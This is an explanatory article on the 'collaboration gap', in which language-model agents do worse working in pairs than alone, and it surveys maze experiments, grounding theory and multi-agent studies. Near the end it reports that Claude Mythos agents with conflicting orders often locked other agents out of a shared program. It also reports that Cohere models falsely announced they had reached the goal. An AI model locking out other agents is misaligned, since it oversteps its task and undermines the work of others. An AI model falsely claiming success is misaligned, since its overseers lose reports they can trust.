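# The collaboration gap between language-model agents: why capable models can fail to communicate with each other

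## What it takes for two language models to work together

The collaboration gap is the drop in a language model's performance when it works with a partner on a task it can solve alone. The term comes from *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), which tested 32 models from 2024 and 2025 on small mazes. Each model worked first alone and then in conversation with a second copy of itself. Nearly every model did worse when working with its copy.

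The finding matters in practice because developers increasingly build systems out of several models, and often none of them can see everything. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, give the example of programming agents that each read different files because the code base is too large for any one of them. Privacy rules and company boundaries also limit what each model can see. In all these cases, the models have to share information with each other.

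### Agents, turns and private information

A language model takes a text and continues it, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when someone gives it a task and connects its output to something else, such as a search tool, a file system or another model. Two agents converse by alternating messages, called turns. To write each turn, an agent can use only the text it receives beforehand and what it learned in training. In the maze experiments, that text contained the agent's own copy of the map, the rules and the dialogue so far. Two copies of one model have the same general knowledge, but a fact given to just one copy reaches the other only if the first includes it in a message.

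The form of that text matters too. Most current chat models recognise only three kinds of message: a system message with general instructions, a user message, and the model's own assistant message. Because none of these is meant for another model, Davidson and colleagues put the partner's words in the user message under the label "other agent", and told each model in the system message that the user was only passing them on. They worried that without the label a model might become too agreeable, since its training shapes how it behaves towards users. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) provides some evidence that the arrangement has an effect. Two models, one of them a Qwen model, reached their goals better in tasks such as bargaining when the dialogue did not run as an exchange between assistant and user.

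Private information means facts needed for the task that only one of the agents can see. Shi and colleagues write the situation as x = (x_A, x_B), where one agent, Alice, sees x_A and the other, Bob, sees x_B, and the correct action depends on both. In a minimal case, each agent holds a number that is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the right answer is the product of the two. Neither agent can do better than a fifty-fifty guess from its own number, but if one sends its number to the other, the recipient can compute the answer.

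Experimenters need a solo baseline to tell whether having to communicate hurts a pair's performance. This baseline is the score of one model working alone with either the whole problem or both halves of the split information. They can compare it with the score of a homogeneous pair (two independent copies of the same model) or a heterogeneous pair (two different models). The homogeneous pair gives the cleaner comparison, because the models in a heterogeneous pair also differ in strength and in habits of expression. If a model can solve a maze from both half-maps, but two copies of it with one half-map each cannot, the trouble probably lies in their communication.

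In a small task, each agent may be able to send the other everything it sees. The map of a six-by-six maze has only 36 symbols, so an agent can type out the whole map in one message, as OpenAI's o3 did. The partner still has to interpret the symbols as the sender meant them. In larger tasks, sending everything may be impossible because messages and inputs have limits, or because one agent cannot process the other's raw data.

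### Grounding

In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) studied how people manage this. They use the term common ground for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that each speaker has and believes the other has too. Grounding is how speakers make sure they mean the same thing by the same words, so that what someone has just said becomes part of the common ground. Both sides need only believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand.

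Clark and Brennan divide a contribution to a conversation into two phases, a presentation, in which the speaker says something, and an acceptance, in which the listener gives evidence of having understood it. In one of their examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". Clark and Brennan hold that Alan had not managed to ask his question until Barbara had checked what he said and he had confirmed it. On their account, people look for positive evidence of understanding as well as signs of trouble. This evidence is usually an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", a next turn that fits the last one, or visible attention.

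Two agents that exchange text can't see each other's gaze or hear a murmur mid-sentence, so their only evidence of being understood is the partner's next message. Clark and Brennan also argue that people minimise their combined effort. A speaker will therefore often give a rough description and rely on the listener to ask for clarification, which works only if the listener asks.

### The human maze game

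Maze tests of cooperation are much older than language models. Garrod and Anderson (1987), in *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, seated pairs of Glasgow undergraduates in separate rooms, each with a screen showing a maze of boxes joined by paths. Each player saw only their own position and goal. Gates blocked some of the paths. When a player stepped on certain boxes, their partner's open gates shut and shut gates opened, but only the partner could identify those boxes. A player who got stuck therefore had to find out where their partner was and tell them how to reach one of those boxes.

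Over 56 games, the players gave 1,396 descriptions of places, which Garrod and Anderson sorted into four kinds. About 37% described a path ("go two along and two up"), 23% used co-ordinates ("C 4"), 23% picked out a line of boxes and a place on it, and 17% relied on a shape, such as the corner of a rectangle. Even a plain word like "row" varied in meaning, with some pairs using it only for horizontal lines and others only for vertical ones. In one game the partners used it in opposite senses until one adopted the other's usage without comment.

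Partners converged on the same kind of description. Of 20 pairs who played more than one game, 10 shared a favourite kind in the first game and 19 in the second. Players rarely negotiated terms explicitly. Garrod and Anderson found this in only 15 games, usually late, and the agreed scheme then predicted just 59% of the descriptions that followed. Instead, players mostly phrased their next description by the same rules they had needed to understand their partner's last one, a habit Garrod and Anderson call output/input co-ordination.

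The habit takes little effort and usually works, but it can hide a misunderstanding, which matters for the experiments with language models. A player assumes agreement as long as the partner's words make sense under the player's own scheme, but the same words can make sense under several schemes. The centre of a five-by-five grid is "C 3" whichever corner one counts from, so two players can both say "C 3", mean the same box, and disagree about nearly every other box. Garrod and Doherty later used the same game in *Conversation, co-ordination and convention* (1994) to study how whole groups settle on a way of describing things.

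### Two agents and one pair of numbers

Davidson and colleagues adopted the maze task because people can describe the same grid in many equally correct ways, while a proposed route is easy to check. Unlike in the Glasgow version, each agent sees about half of the cells. The two agents move a single shared marker and must agree on every step.

In one exchange between two copies of grok-3, a model from xAI, grounding failed. The first agent wrote its co-ordinates as (row, column) without stating the order, and the second used (column, row) for its own map. Swapping the two numbers reflects the grid across its diagonal, so in a six-by-six maze the 6 cells on the diagonal keep their co-ordinates and the other 30 do not. The start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), were both on the diagonal, so everything seemed to match when the agents compared them.

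| Written as | Read as (row, column) | Read as (column, row) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | the start | the start |
| (1, 2) | right of the start, open | below the start, a wall |
| (2, 1) | below the start, a wall | right of the start, open |
| (5, 5) | the goal | the goal |

The first agent proposed moving right to (1, 2), which was open. The second agent objected because its own map showed a wall at what it called (1, 2), which was actually the cell below the start. It suggested moving down to (2, 1) instead. The first agent apologised for its earlier suggestion and called the new move safe, although it led into that same wall.

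A second mistake helped lead them there. The first agent had also listed (2, 1) as a clear path, although that cell was hidden on its map, and the second agent relied on this. The agents had enough information to notice the mix-up over co-ordinates. The first agent's map showed a path at (1, 2) and its partner reported a wall there, which could only happen if one of them had made an error or they were talking about different cells. The first agent resolved the conflict by deciding that a wall on either map counted as a wall, where a person might have asked which number was the row. *The Challenge of Dialogue*, a book chapter, opens with a human pair from the Glasgow game in a similar muddle. They misunderstand each other for seven lines, then one of them asks a worried question, and by the twelfth line they agree on the place and how to describe it.

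### What training rewards

Whether we should expect language models to be good at this depends partly on how they learn. Training usually begins with imitation, in which the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous quantity of text. *DeepSeek-V4*, a family of models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, was trained this way on more than 32 trillion tokens. Such text includes a good deal of human conversation, so the model has at least been trained on examples of people asking what the other person meant.

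Next, developers turn the model into an assistant. They train it on examples of good replies and then on preferences, often by having people judge replies and training a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. A further stage rewards results that a program can check. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists reward models built on human feedback alongside rewards for code that runs and for correct solutions to mathematical problems. Answer-correctness training rewards a model for a correct final answer but not for how well it informs a partner.

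Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, its teacher, which is usually larger. Gemma 3, whose 27-billion-parameter version was used in the maze experiments, was trained partly in this way. The student need not be smaller. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained one unified model to match them. The unified model generates its own text, and training moves its next-token probabilities closer to the teachers' by reducing the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between them. For a student's probabilities s and a teacher's probabilities t, this is the sum of s · log(s/t) over all possible next tokens, and it is zero when the two agree. A student can learn only what the teacher's outputs show, which is one reason to suspect that distillation might impair communication.

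As developers usually describe these stages, none of them has the model write for another agent that holds its own private information. *DeepSeek-V4* names mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following as examples of the fields covered in training. Work with a partner is not among them, but the list is only of examples. "Agent" training generally means using tools over many steps and learning from what the environment returns. The clearest exception is Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which was trained as an orchestrator, a model that divides a job among as many as 100 sub-agents. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) identifies it as the only public industrial case in which a developer explicitly discloses such training. An orchestrator does write for other agents, but it gives them assignments, whereas two equal partners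 who each hold half the facts must exchange information. Companies publish little about how they train their strongest closed models, so saying that developers seldom train models to work together is a fair description of the public record and a guess about the rest.

Standard benchmarks have a similar gap because they score only the assistant's reply, as Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) point out. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* had models answer a question and then write the user's next turn, and measured how often that turn reacted to the answer. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 41.6% in the smallest model to 96.8% in the largest, yet five of the eight models never produced a real reaction when they always chose the most likely next token. With more random sampling, Qwen3.5-27B reacted 22% of the time, so it had some of the ability. These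 results are only indirect evidence about collaboration, because playing a user is a different task from informing a partner.

### Three explanations

Davidson and colleagues regard communication as a separate skill, a "distinct axis of capability", that training for correct answers leaves out. Another view is that stronger models outgrow the gap. There is some evidence for this in the results of OpenAI's gpt-5, which barely lost performance when it worked with a copy of itself on larger mazes. A third view is that the problem lies in the channel through which agents exchange messages. Consistent with this view, Shi and colleagues have agents send calibrated probabilities, which match how often the stated thing turns out to be true, instead of only their choice of action.

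The views lead to different expectations. If communicating is a separate skill, a model can get better at solving problems without becoming a better partner, and training with partners should help where more training on answers does not. If models lose the weakness as they get stronger, the gap should shrink from one generation to the next even if no one works on it directly. If the channel causes the gap, the same models should do better as soon as someone changes what they send or how it reaches them. Much also depends on whether agents say too little or fail to use what they are told, whether distillation makes the gap worse, and how much of the gap a better prompt can close without new training.

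## The view that communicating is a separate skill that training for correct answers leaves out

On this view, a model can become very good at solving problems without learning to tell a partner what the partner needs to know. The main evidence is the maze experiment that gave the collaboration gap its name. Davidson and colleagues first reported it in November 2025 and published a revised version at COLM 2026, a conference on language modelling. The experiment is good evidence that the gap exists, but much weaker evidence that training for correct answers causes it.

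### The maze task

In the main experiments each maze is a six-by-six grid in which 30% of the cells are walls, and the shortest route from start to goal takes 7 to 9 steps on average. Davidson and colleagues chose these settings so that most models could solve the mazes alone. A program makes two copies of each maze and hides about half the cells of each copy at random, in such a way that the two copies together still show everything. A smaller example that they print with their prompts looks like this, where @ is the start, * the goal, a dot an open cell, # a wall and ? a hidden cell:

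```
First agent     Second agent    Whole maze
@ . ? ? ?       @ ? . . .       @ . . . .
. ? . . ?       ? . ? ? #       . . . . #
# ? ? ? .       ? # . . ?       # # . . .
? . . . ?       # ? ? ? .       # . . . .
. ? ? # *       ? # # ? *       . # # # *
```

One of the shortest routes goes right twice, down twice, right twice and down twice. Of the seven cells between start and goal on this route, the first agent can see three and the second can see the other four. Neither agent can plan the route from its own map, and the second can't confirm the first move, because its map shows neither of the cells next to the start.

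A move takes effect as soon as both agents agree to it, and stepping into a wall ends the game. The agents are supposed to write "ACTI!" when they reach the goal, and the conversation stops when one of them writes it or after 50 turns. Davidson and colleagues prescribed no other message format, so the agents could use co-ordinates, directions or a drawing of the map. They wanted to see how agents manage without a protocol, since agents built by different companies may not share one. They also point out that benchmarks with fixed roles and formats make it hard to separate the difficulty of a task from the difficulty of communicating about it.

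A simple program can't extract the route from a free conversation, so a third model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1, reads each transcript and records the moves the agents agreed on and the co-ordinate system they seem to have used. A program then checks the route against the real maze under many possible systems and keeps the reading most favourable to the agents, so a pair isn't penalised for counting from an unusual corner. Numbered co-ordinates alone allow 16 systems, because counting can start from 0 or 1 and from any of four corners, and either the row or the column can come first.

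### Why there are three conditions

Davidson and colleagues tested each model about 100 times in each of three conditions, using fixed random seeds to make the comparison between models fair.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| One model with the whole map | Reading the map and planning a route |
| One model with both half-maps | The same, plus merging the two halves |
| Two copies with one half-map each | The same, plus exchanging the halves and agreeing on moves in conversation |

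The difference in performance between one model with the whole map and one with both half-maps shows how much is lost when the model has to merge the information itself. Comparing one model that has both half-maps with two copies that have one each shows how much is lost when the work has to be done through conversation. Without the condition in which one model gets both half-maps, a pair's failure could just mean that the model is bad at laying one grid over another. The results below show that some models did have trouble with this.

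*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a pair of agents, each with half the information, can never do better than an ideal solver with all of it, because the solver could work out anything the pair could. The pair can match the ideal solver if their messages can carry everything each agent knows, as they can in a six-by-six maze. The gap must therefore come from how the models handle the conversation, not from the limits of the channel.

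"Handling the conversation" covers more than informing a partner. A model working alone submits its whole route at once, while a pair commits to one move at a time and must track its position over many messages. Davidson and colleagues did not test a single model that had both half-maps and moved step by step, so some of the gap may come from losing track of position, which could also happen to a model working alone on a long task. They noticed that smaller models often gave moves as directions instead of co-ordinates, which makes the marker's position harder to track.

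A model working alone also gets a "critic" step, in which it can review and correct its route, while the pair has no formal equivalent. Sun and colleagues copied this step in their own experiments, arguing that each message from a partner already serves as a review of the answer. They found that the critic step added only a small part of the solo score, far less than the gap they measured.

### Partial credit and full success

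The main score is the weighted outcome, (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and b is the remaining distance to the goal from the last valid position the pair reached. (The first version of the paper swaps the definitions of a and b, and the published version corrects this.) In the example maze, a is 8. If a pair makes the first five moves of the route above and then stops because one agent wrongly announces that they have arrived, three steps remain, so the score is (8 − 3)/8 = 0.625. A pair that reaches the goal scores 1, and a pair that ends up farther from the goal than it started gets a negative score.

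Partial credit separates a pair that fails on the last step from one that fails on the first. But the average can look respectable when pairs rarely finish, so it needs to be read beside the share of mazes solved. Davidson and colleagues report both figures for many of their pairs, including these:

| Two copies of | Weighted outcome | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0.85 | 72% |
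| gpt-4.1 (OpenAI) | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0.48 | 23% |
| grok-3 (xAI) | 0.41 | 13% |
| command-a (Cohere) | 0.38 | 2% |

Pairs of gpt-4.1 agents averaged 0.55 with partial credit but solved fewer than a quarter of the mazes. Since each solved maze counts as 1, the failed runs must have averaged about 0.42, so many of them got partway to the goal before going wrong. Grok-3 and command-a have similar partial-credit scores, but grok-3 pairs solved several times as many mazes.

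A pair can get most moves right and still solve few mazes. If it had an 83% chance of getting each of eight moves right, and its first mistake ended the run, it would solve 0.83⁸, or about 23%, of the mazes. This is only an illustration, because mistakes in a conversation are not independent, and a mix-up over rows and columns can spoil every move that follows.

Neither measure accounts for route length. In one run, two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 visited almost every open cell and used all 50 turns before reaching the goal.

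### Results for the 32 models

With the whole map, most models scored above 0.5 and half of them solved nearly every maze. About a third did significantly worse when they had to combine two half-maps. When two copies of a model had to work together, nearly all models scored significantly lower than they had alone. OpenAI's gpt-5 was the clearest exception. Larger models and models that reason at length before answering tended to be better partners, although grok-3 did worse than the smaller grok-3-mini.

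The best evidence for a separate skill comes from comparing two models that can each solve the mazes alone, OpenAI's o3 and gpt-4.1-mini. Pairs of o3 solved 66% of the mazes and pairs of gpt-4.1-mini only 1%. Such a large difference would be surprising if a pair's success depended only on its members' ability to solve mazes. The two models' opening messages were also very different. In the example Davidson and colleagues print, o3 listed every cell with its co-ordinates, explained how it was counting and asked for the cells it couldn't see. Gpt-4.1-mini explained some of the symbols and asked what its partner saw around the start.

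Sun and colleagues tested whether the gap extends beyond mazes. They built 32 puzzles, split the information in each between two agents, and ran 11 models from seven providers. Some puzzles were spatial, some asked about relations such as links in a graph, and some required an arrangement that satisfied a set of constraints, such as a seating plan. The weakest models lost roughly half their solo score when they had to work with a copy of themselves. Every model lost most on the spatial puzzles and least on the constraint puzzles, where two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than one alone, as did two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

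Davidson and colleagues conjecture that mazes give a lower bound on the gap, which may be wider in real work such as programming. This could be right, but of the puzzles that Sun and colleagues tried, those most like mazes showed the largest losses. Programming agents can also run tests and read error messages, which might expose a misunderstanding earlier. Both studies used only artificial tasks, so neither shows how large the gap is in practice.

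*CollabSim* (2026) provides some support from different tasks, taken from research on how people use computers to work together. It concludes that collaborative competence "cannot be reduced to stronger task-solving ability alone". In one task, agents had to pool facts spread across the group. Even when their prompts included theories of collaboration, the agents sometimes used the theories as a form of politeness and agreed early, without finding out what the others knew.

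### Whether the measurements could have produced the gap

A lack of room for the text is unlikely to explain why pairs fail, even though a conversation gives a model more to read than a single question does. Davidson and colleagues report that the conversations usually ended within 20 to 40 messages, with a median message length of under 100 tokens. Even 50 messages of 200 tokens each would total only 10,000 tokens, which these models could easily take in. A model can still lose track of its position in a short text, however.

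The turn limit doesn't explain much either. A route of nine steps takes 18 messages if the agents use one to propose each move and another to accept it, which leaves plenty of the 50 turns for sharing maps. Failed runs seldom reached the limit. Sun and colleagues used the same limit and got the same result when they excluded the runs that reached it.

Using a language model as grader is a more serious concern, because gpt-4.1 might misread transcripts or favour other OpenAI models. To check this, Davidson and colleagues had gpt-4.1, o3 and Google's gemini-2.5-flash regrade 485 pair transcripts from 14 models. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.87 when gpt-4.1 graded the same transcripts three times and 0.77 across the three graders. Replacing gpt-4.1's verdict with a majority vote changed the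 average weighted outcome by only about 0.01, and they found no sign that gpt-4.1 favoured particular companies' models.

The figures for fully solved mazes are less reliable. When gpt-4.1 counted a run as solved, at least one of the other graders disagreed 29% of the time, compared with 5% for runs it counted as failed. Stricter grading would therefore mostly lower the pairs' success rates and make the gap larger. But the stricter grader isn't always right. Davidson and colleagues checked the disputed gpt-5 runs by hand and found that the failure verdicts were mistaken.

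Another objection is that the prompt told the agents that the game was timed and that they should "hurry up", which might have led them to skip exchanging maps. The solo prompt contained the same line, so the line alone can't account for the difference between the conditions. But it could do more harm in a conversation, where checking what the partner means takes extra messages. The solo prompt also told the model that it had one shot and should plan its moves carefully, which the prompt for pairs did not. Davidson and colleagues report no test without the instruction to hurry, so its effect remains unknown.

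They used the same instructions for every model and acknowledge that other wording would probably suit some models better. The scores therefore measure how well the models collaborated under this prompt, and some models may be able to collaborate better with a different one.

The scores for a few models are clearly too low. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes explored the maze separately, which the rules didn't forbid, but the grading program couldn't interpret this and recorded a failure. GPT-5 lost some runs because it wrote positions in a format the program didn't recognise, such as "r1c2" for row 1, column 2. Apart from these grading problems, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes got stuck repeatedly asking its partner to confirm the previous move.

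Cohere's command-a and command-r tended to end the conversation by writing "ACTI!" too early, hallucinating that they had already succeeded. Davidson and colleagues noticed the problem too late to change the instructions, and they treat these models' scores as lower bounds. Announcing success too early may be poor collaboration or a difficulty with one unusual instruction, and the experiment can't separate the two. Without Claude Sonnet 4 and all three Cohere models, 28 models would remain, and the overall result doesn't depend on the four.

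### From the gap to training

The argument that training leaves out a skill begins with mazes that a model can solve alone when it has both half-maps. If two copies of the model, each with one half, fail on the same mazes, they must lack something other than the ability to read the grid, merge the halves and plan a route. The missing skill could be judging what the partner needs to know, or noticing that the partner counts columns first.

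Training may explain why models lack this skill. A model rewarded for correct answers gets the same reward whether or not an agent with different information could have acted on what the model wrote. Training on people's preferences does reward clear writing, but the reader is a user who wants an answer, and most users don't hold information the model needs, such as the other half of a map. Davidson and colleagues note that research on collaboration has mostly studied models as helpful assistants, and that nobody knows how well the skills learned in that role transfer to working with another model.

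They conclude that the gap reveals a "blindspot in current training paradigms" and that developers should train for collaboration directly. In support, they quote the computer scientist Barbara Grosz, who argued in a 1994 address that the abilities needed for collaboration must be designed into a system from the start. The first version of the paper says that current training strategies "fail to capture" the ability to collaborate, while the published version says, a little more cautiously, that they "insufficiently capture" it.

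The more cautious wording fits the results better. Pairs of gpt-5 solved 97% of the mazes, so that model's training was evidently enough for this task. OpenAI might have trained it to work with partners, or the skill might have come from more general training. The results are consistent with either explanation.

The larger problem is that Davidson and colleagues changed the models' working conditions but not their training. They can say with some confidence that conversation lowered the scores, because they compared the same model with and without it. They had only finished models to support the claim about training, and those models differ in size, data and method all at once. Nobody trained one copy of a model for correct answers and another to inform a partner, then compared the two in the mazes.

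The evidence about training is at best correlational. It may not be even that, because a correlation would require some models to have had more practice with partners than others, and there is no public sign that any of the 32 had much. The experiment shows a weakness in models that probably lacked such practice, but not whether practice would have removed it or whether more training for correct answers would have left it in place.

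One rival explanation is that the mazes were too easy for a single model. Half the models scored close to perfectly with the whole map, so those scores couldn't distinguish a model that barely coped from one with ability to spare. The difference showed on larger mazes. With two half-maps, most models' scores fell sharply once the grid was bigger than six by six, while o3 and gpt-5 still did well up to twelve by twelve. When o3 does better than gpt-4.1-mini in a pair, part of the reason may be that o3 finds the maze easier and has more capacity left for communicating with its partner. In that case, communicating may be less of a separate skill than it looks, and general improvement could supply much of it.

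The models may also have the skill but not use it unless told to. Sun and colleagues added instructions to the prompt, for example to ask the partner for missing facts and to recheck an answer before accepting it. This closed about 38% of the gap without new training, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. The result weakens the claim that the models lack the skill, because at least part of the gap came from not using it. Training could still be responsible for that, since a model that is never rewarded for questioning a partner is unlikely to do so unprompted.

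## The view that stronger models outgrow the problem

On this view, the collaboration gap is an ordinary weakness that shrinks as models become more capable, even if no one trains them to work together. Few researchers argue this outright, and the case for it is mostly inferred from results published for other reasons. Much of the support comes from the maze experiment, but Davidson and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from it.

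### Strong models in the mazes

The best model in the maze experiment leaves almost no gap to explain. Two copies of gpt-5 came close to a perfect score on the six-by-six mazes, and several other models also did well with a copy of themselves:

| Two copies of | Reasons at length before replying | Weighted outcome | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 (OpenAI) | yes | 0.99 | 97% |
| grok-4 (xAI) | yes | 0.92 | 84% |
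| grok-3-mini (xAI) | yes | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | yes | 0.88 | 66% |
| gemini-2.5-pro (Google) | yes | 0.84 | 74% |
| gpt-4.1 (OpenAI) | no | 0.55 | 23% |
| grok-3 (xAI) | no | 0.41 | 13% |
| gpt-5-nano (OpenAI) | yes | 0.38 | 5% |

Newer flagship models did far better than older ones. Grok-4 more than doubled the score of grok-3, and gpt-5 nearly doubled that of gpt-4.1. This is what we would expect if models outgrow the problem, but both developers had also switched from a model that answers directly to one that reasons at length first. We can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from that switch and how much from greater capability in general.

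Davidson and colleagues also tested pairs of some of the strongest models on eight-by-eight and ten-by-ten mazes. A ten-by-ten maze has 100 cells, compared with 36 in a six-by-six maze, so the agents have more map to exchange. Gpt-5 did almost as well as on the six-by-six mazes, while every other model in this test did considerably worse. Those models had scored well on the smaller mazes partly because the task was easy. The same could be true of gpt-5 on ten-by-ten mazes, since it still solved twelve-by-twelve mazes perfectly when working alone. The gap might reappear on a task near the limit of what gpt-5 can do alone.

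Part of the strong models' advantage seems to come from planning. Davidson and colleagues used language models to annotate transcripts from 53 pairings. Runs where the agents planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, and runs where they looked only at the next few cells averaged 0.47. Pairings with strong models planned ahead more often, but that comparison is partly circular because the same experiment was used to rank models as strong, medium or weak.

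Strong models can also repair misunderstandings. In one run, grok-3-mini proposed a move from (1, 2) to (2, 2), and its partner, Google's gemini-2.5-flash, wrongly objected and suggested going back. Grok-3-mini identified the confusion, went over the map information again and checked whether its partner agreed. The partner then acknowledged its mistake. Clark and Brennan described this kind of checking in people.

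### Whether reasoning models count against the separate-skill view

Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before each reply, which their partner doesn't see. Developers produce these models largely by training them to give correct answers, so they have probably had more of this training than the other models in the experiment. The reasoning model grok-3-mini scored more than twice as high as the larger grok-3, which suggests that such training helps communication at least somewhat.

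This counts against the strong form of the separate-skill view, which holds that a model can keep improving its answers without becoming a better partner. It counts less against the weaker claim that training for answers is a slow and unreliable way to produce good partners. The two grok models also differ in more than their reasoning. It would be a cleaner test to run one model on the mazes with reasoning on and then off, but Davidson and colleagues report no such comparison.

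Reasoning might help even if a model learns nothing about partners from it. Before each message, the model can merge the maps, work out where the marker is and check its partner's last claim. More thought before each reply might have been enough for the two grok-3 agents to notice that they had mixed up rows and columns.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) offers a little evidence for this view, from a test that changed only the amount of reasoning. One agent held a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries, and a second agent had to look up one of them to give the final answer. When Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B received the whole table in a compressed code, it answered correctly in 22 of 25 cases. With the same prompt and eight times the reasoning allowance, it got all 25 right. Three errors are very few, and reading a coded table is much simpler than holding a conversation. Still,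 in those three cases the model had all the information it needed and failed to use it correctly until it could reason for longer.

Reasoning alone isn't enough, however. Gpt-5-nano also reasons before it replies, but its pairs did about as badly as pairs of gpt-4.1-mini, which scored 0.39 without reasoning first.

### Teams compared with independent attempts

Models from 2026 can gain a lot from talking to each other. Park, Kontonis and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley gave several copies of a model the same task and a shared workspace (*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, 2026). The agents had no assigned roles and posted their results and failures to a common log. The researchers prompted them to start from different approaches and to adopt a partner's only if it was clearly better.

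The first test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games that an agent must learn to play without instructions. Teams of three Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents completed games in 4.6% of runs, and teams of five in 8.0%. It took 13 independent agents to match the team of three and 33 to match the team of five, even though independent agents got credit if any one of them completed the game. The gains came from only four of the 25 games. In one of these, an agent working alone failed in all 64 runs, while teams of five succeeded in 65% of theirs.

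The results carried over to two engineering tasks. One was to write a program that packs irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. The best team of three Sonnet 4.6 agents scored 0.945 within three hours, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 solo runs and 0.894 for the previous record. The other was to compress a program that recognises handwritten digits while keeping its accuracy at or above 99.4%. Four agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got it down to 1,957 bytes in 96 hours. The best of four independent agents reached 3,160 bytes, and the best human solution was 2,461 bytes.

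Agents in the packing run sometimes communicated effectively. One agent suggested placing each piece where it would touch the most filled cells, but its implementation was slow. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message, without reading its code, and made it fast enough to use. A third then extended the rule to count contact with the walls of the box.

Park and colleagues explain the gains with a simple model. Suppose a task needs m improvements in sequence, and agent i takes time X_ij to find improvement j. Independent agents succeed when the fastest of them has found all m, while a team can take each improvement from whichever agent finds it first:

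```
T_independent = min over i of (X_i1 + X_i2 + ... + X_im)
T_team        = (min over i of X_i1) + ... + (min over i of X_im)
```

If one agent needs one hour for the first step and nine for the second, and another needs eight and then two, each takes ten hours alone. Together they can finish in three. The model assumes that agents can pass on an improvement perfectly and confirm that it works. When the task has only one step (m = 1), there is nothing to pass on, and working together takes as long as the faster agent working alone.

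Agents that communicated did worse than independent agents when these conditions failed or resources were short. In the games, independent agents did better until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. When five agents had to share the budget of one, they did worse than a single agent in both games where Park and colleagues tried this. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, pairs that communicated solved 60.7% of the tasks, and pairs of independent agents solved 62.4%. The official check runs only after the agents finish, so they often couldn't tell whether a partner's idea had worked. The scoring also favoured the independent agents, which had two chances to submit a correct result while the communicating pair had one.

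These results are consistent with the collaboration gap because they use a different baseline. Every agent in these experiments saw the whole task, so none depended on a partner for private information. Park and colleagues compared agents that talk with agents that don't, whereas the maze experiment compared two agents that each had half the information with one agent that had all of it. A pair could easily do better than two isolated attempts and still do worse than a single agent with all the information.

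Park and colleagues' closest test to the maze comparison gave a single agent five times the usual budget in two games. The teams of five still did better, but communication had already helped in both games. The experiments also compare teams and individuals running the same model, so they don't show whether stronger models communicate better.

### Anthropic's groups of Claude models

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) comes closer to answering that question, because it compares several generations of Claude. Its experiments differ in how much the agents depend on each other.

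In the first, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and shared their findings on a forum. The group running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while independent agents assigned to particular parts of the code found 21. The group used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the code assigned to the independent agents. Within that code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the group added coverage, but there is little sign that communication made the search more efficient. An agent that missed a flaw also did not harm the other agents' work.

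The second task required more coordination. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game in one shared code base, and all the games were bad. In the largest groups, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but they merged few of them because the changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, largely by keeping each agent to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, merged most of its changes while its agents worked on the same files. Telling the agents which teams to form, or appointing one as chief executive, made little difference.

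This is progress from one generation to the next, but it doesn't closely track general capability. Mythos Preview belongs to a more powerful class than Sonnet 5, yet its agents mostly avoided sharing work. Avoiding a partner's files is a sensible way to prevent conflicts, but it wouldn't help two agents that each held half a map.

The third experiment resembles the mazes most, because each agent had private information and Anthropic also measured a solo baseline. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The shared facts favoured the wrong option, but the agents' private facts together favoured the right one. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly almost every time. A majority chose correctly in about 85% of groups running Claude Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% of groups running the other models. Guessing would have given about 50%, so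 most groups were following the misleading shared facts.

This is the strongest evidence from 2026 for the view that models outgrow the gap. Mythos 5 lost about 15 percentage points when working in a group, while the other models lost more than 60. Anthropic reports that performance on this task "scales with model intelligence". But the gap hadn't closed even for Mythos 5, on a task that was easy for a single agent.

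Anthropic nevertheless concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence". One reason is a further experiment in which three agents had orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. Almost all the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, but the Mythos models often locked the other agents out first. Because the agents had conflicting orders, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model can inform a willing partner. Anthropic's results on pooling facts support the view that stronger models outgrow the problem more than its conclusion suggests.

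As with gpt-5, the results don't show whether Mythos 5 did better because it is more capable in general or because its developer trained it to work with other agents. The second explanation would support the view that collaboration is a separate skill.

### Capable models that make poor partners

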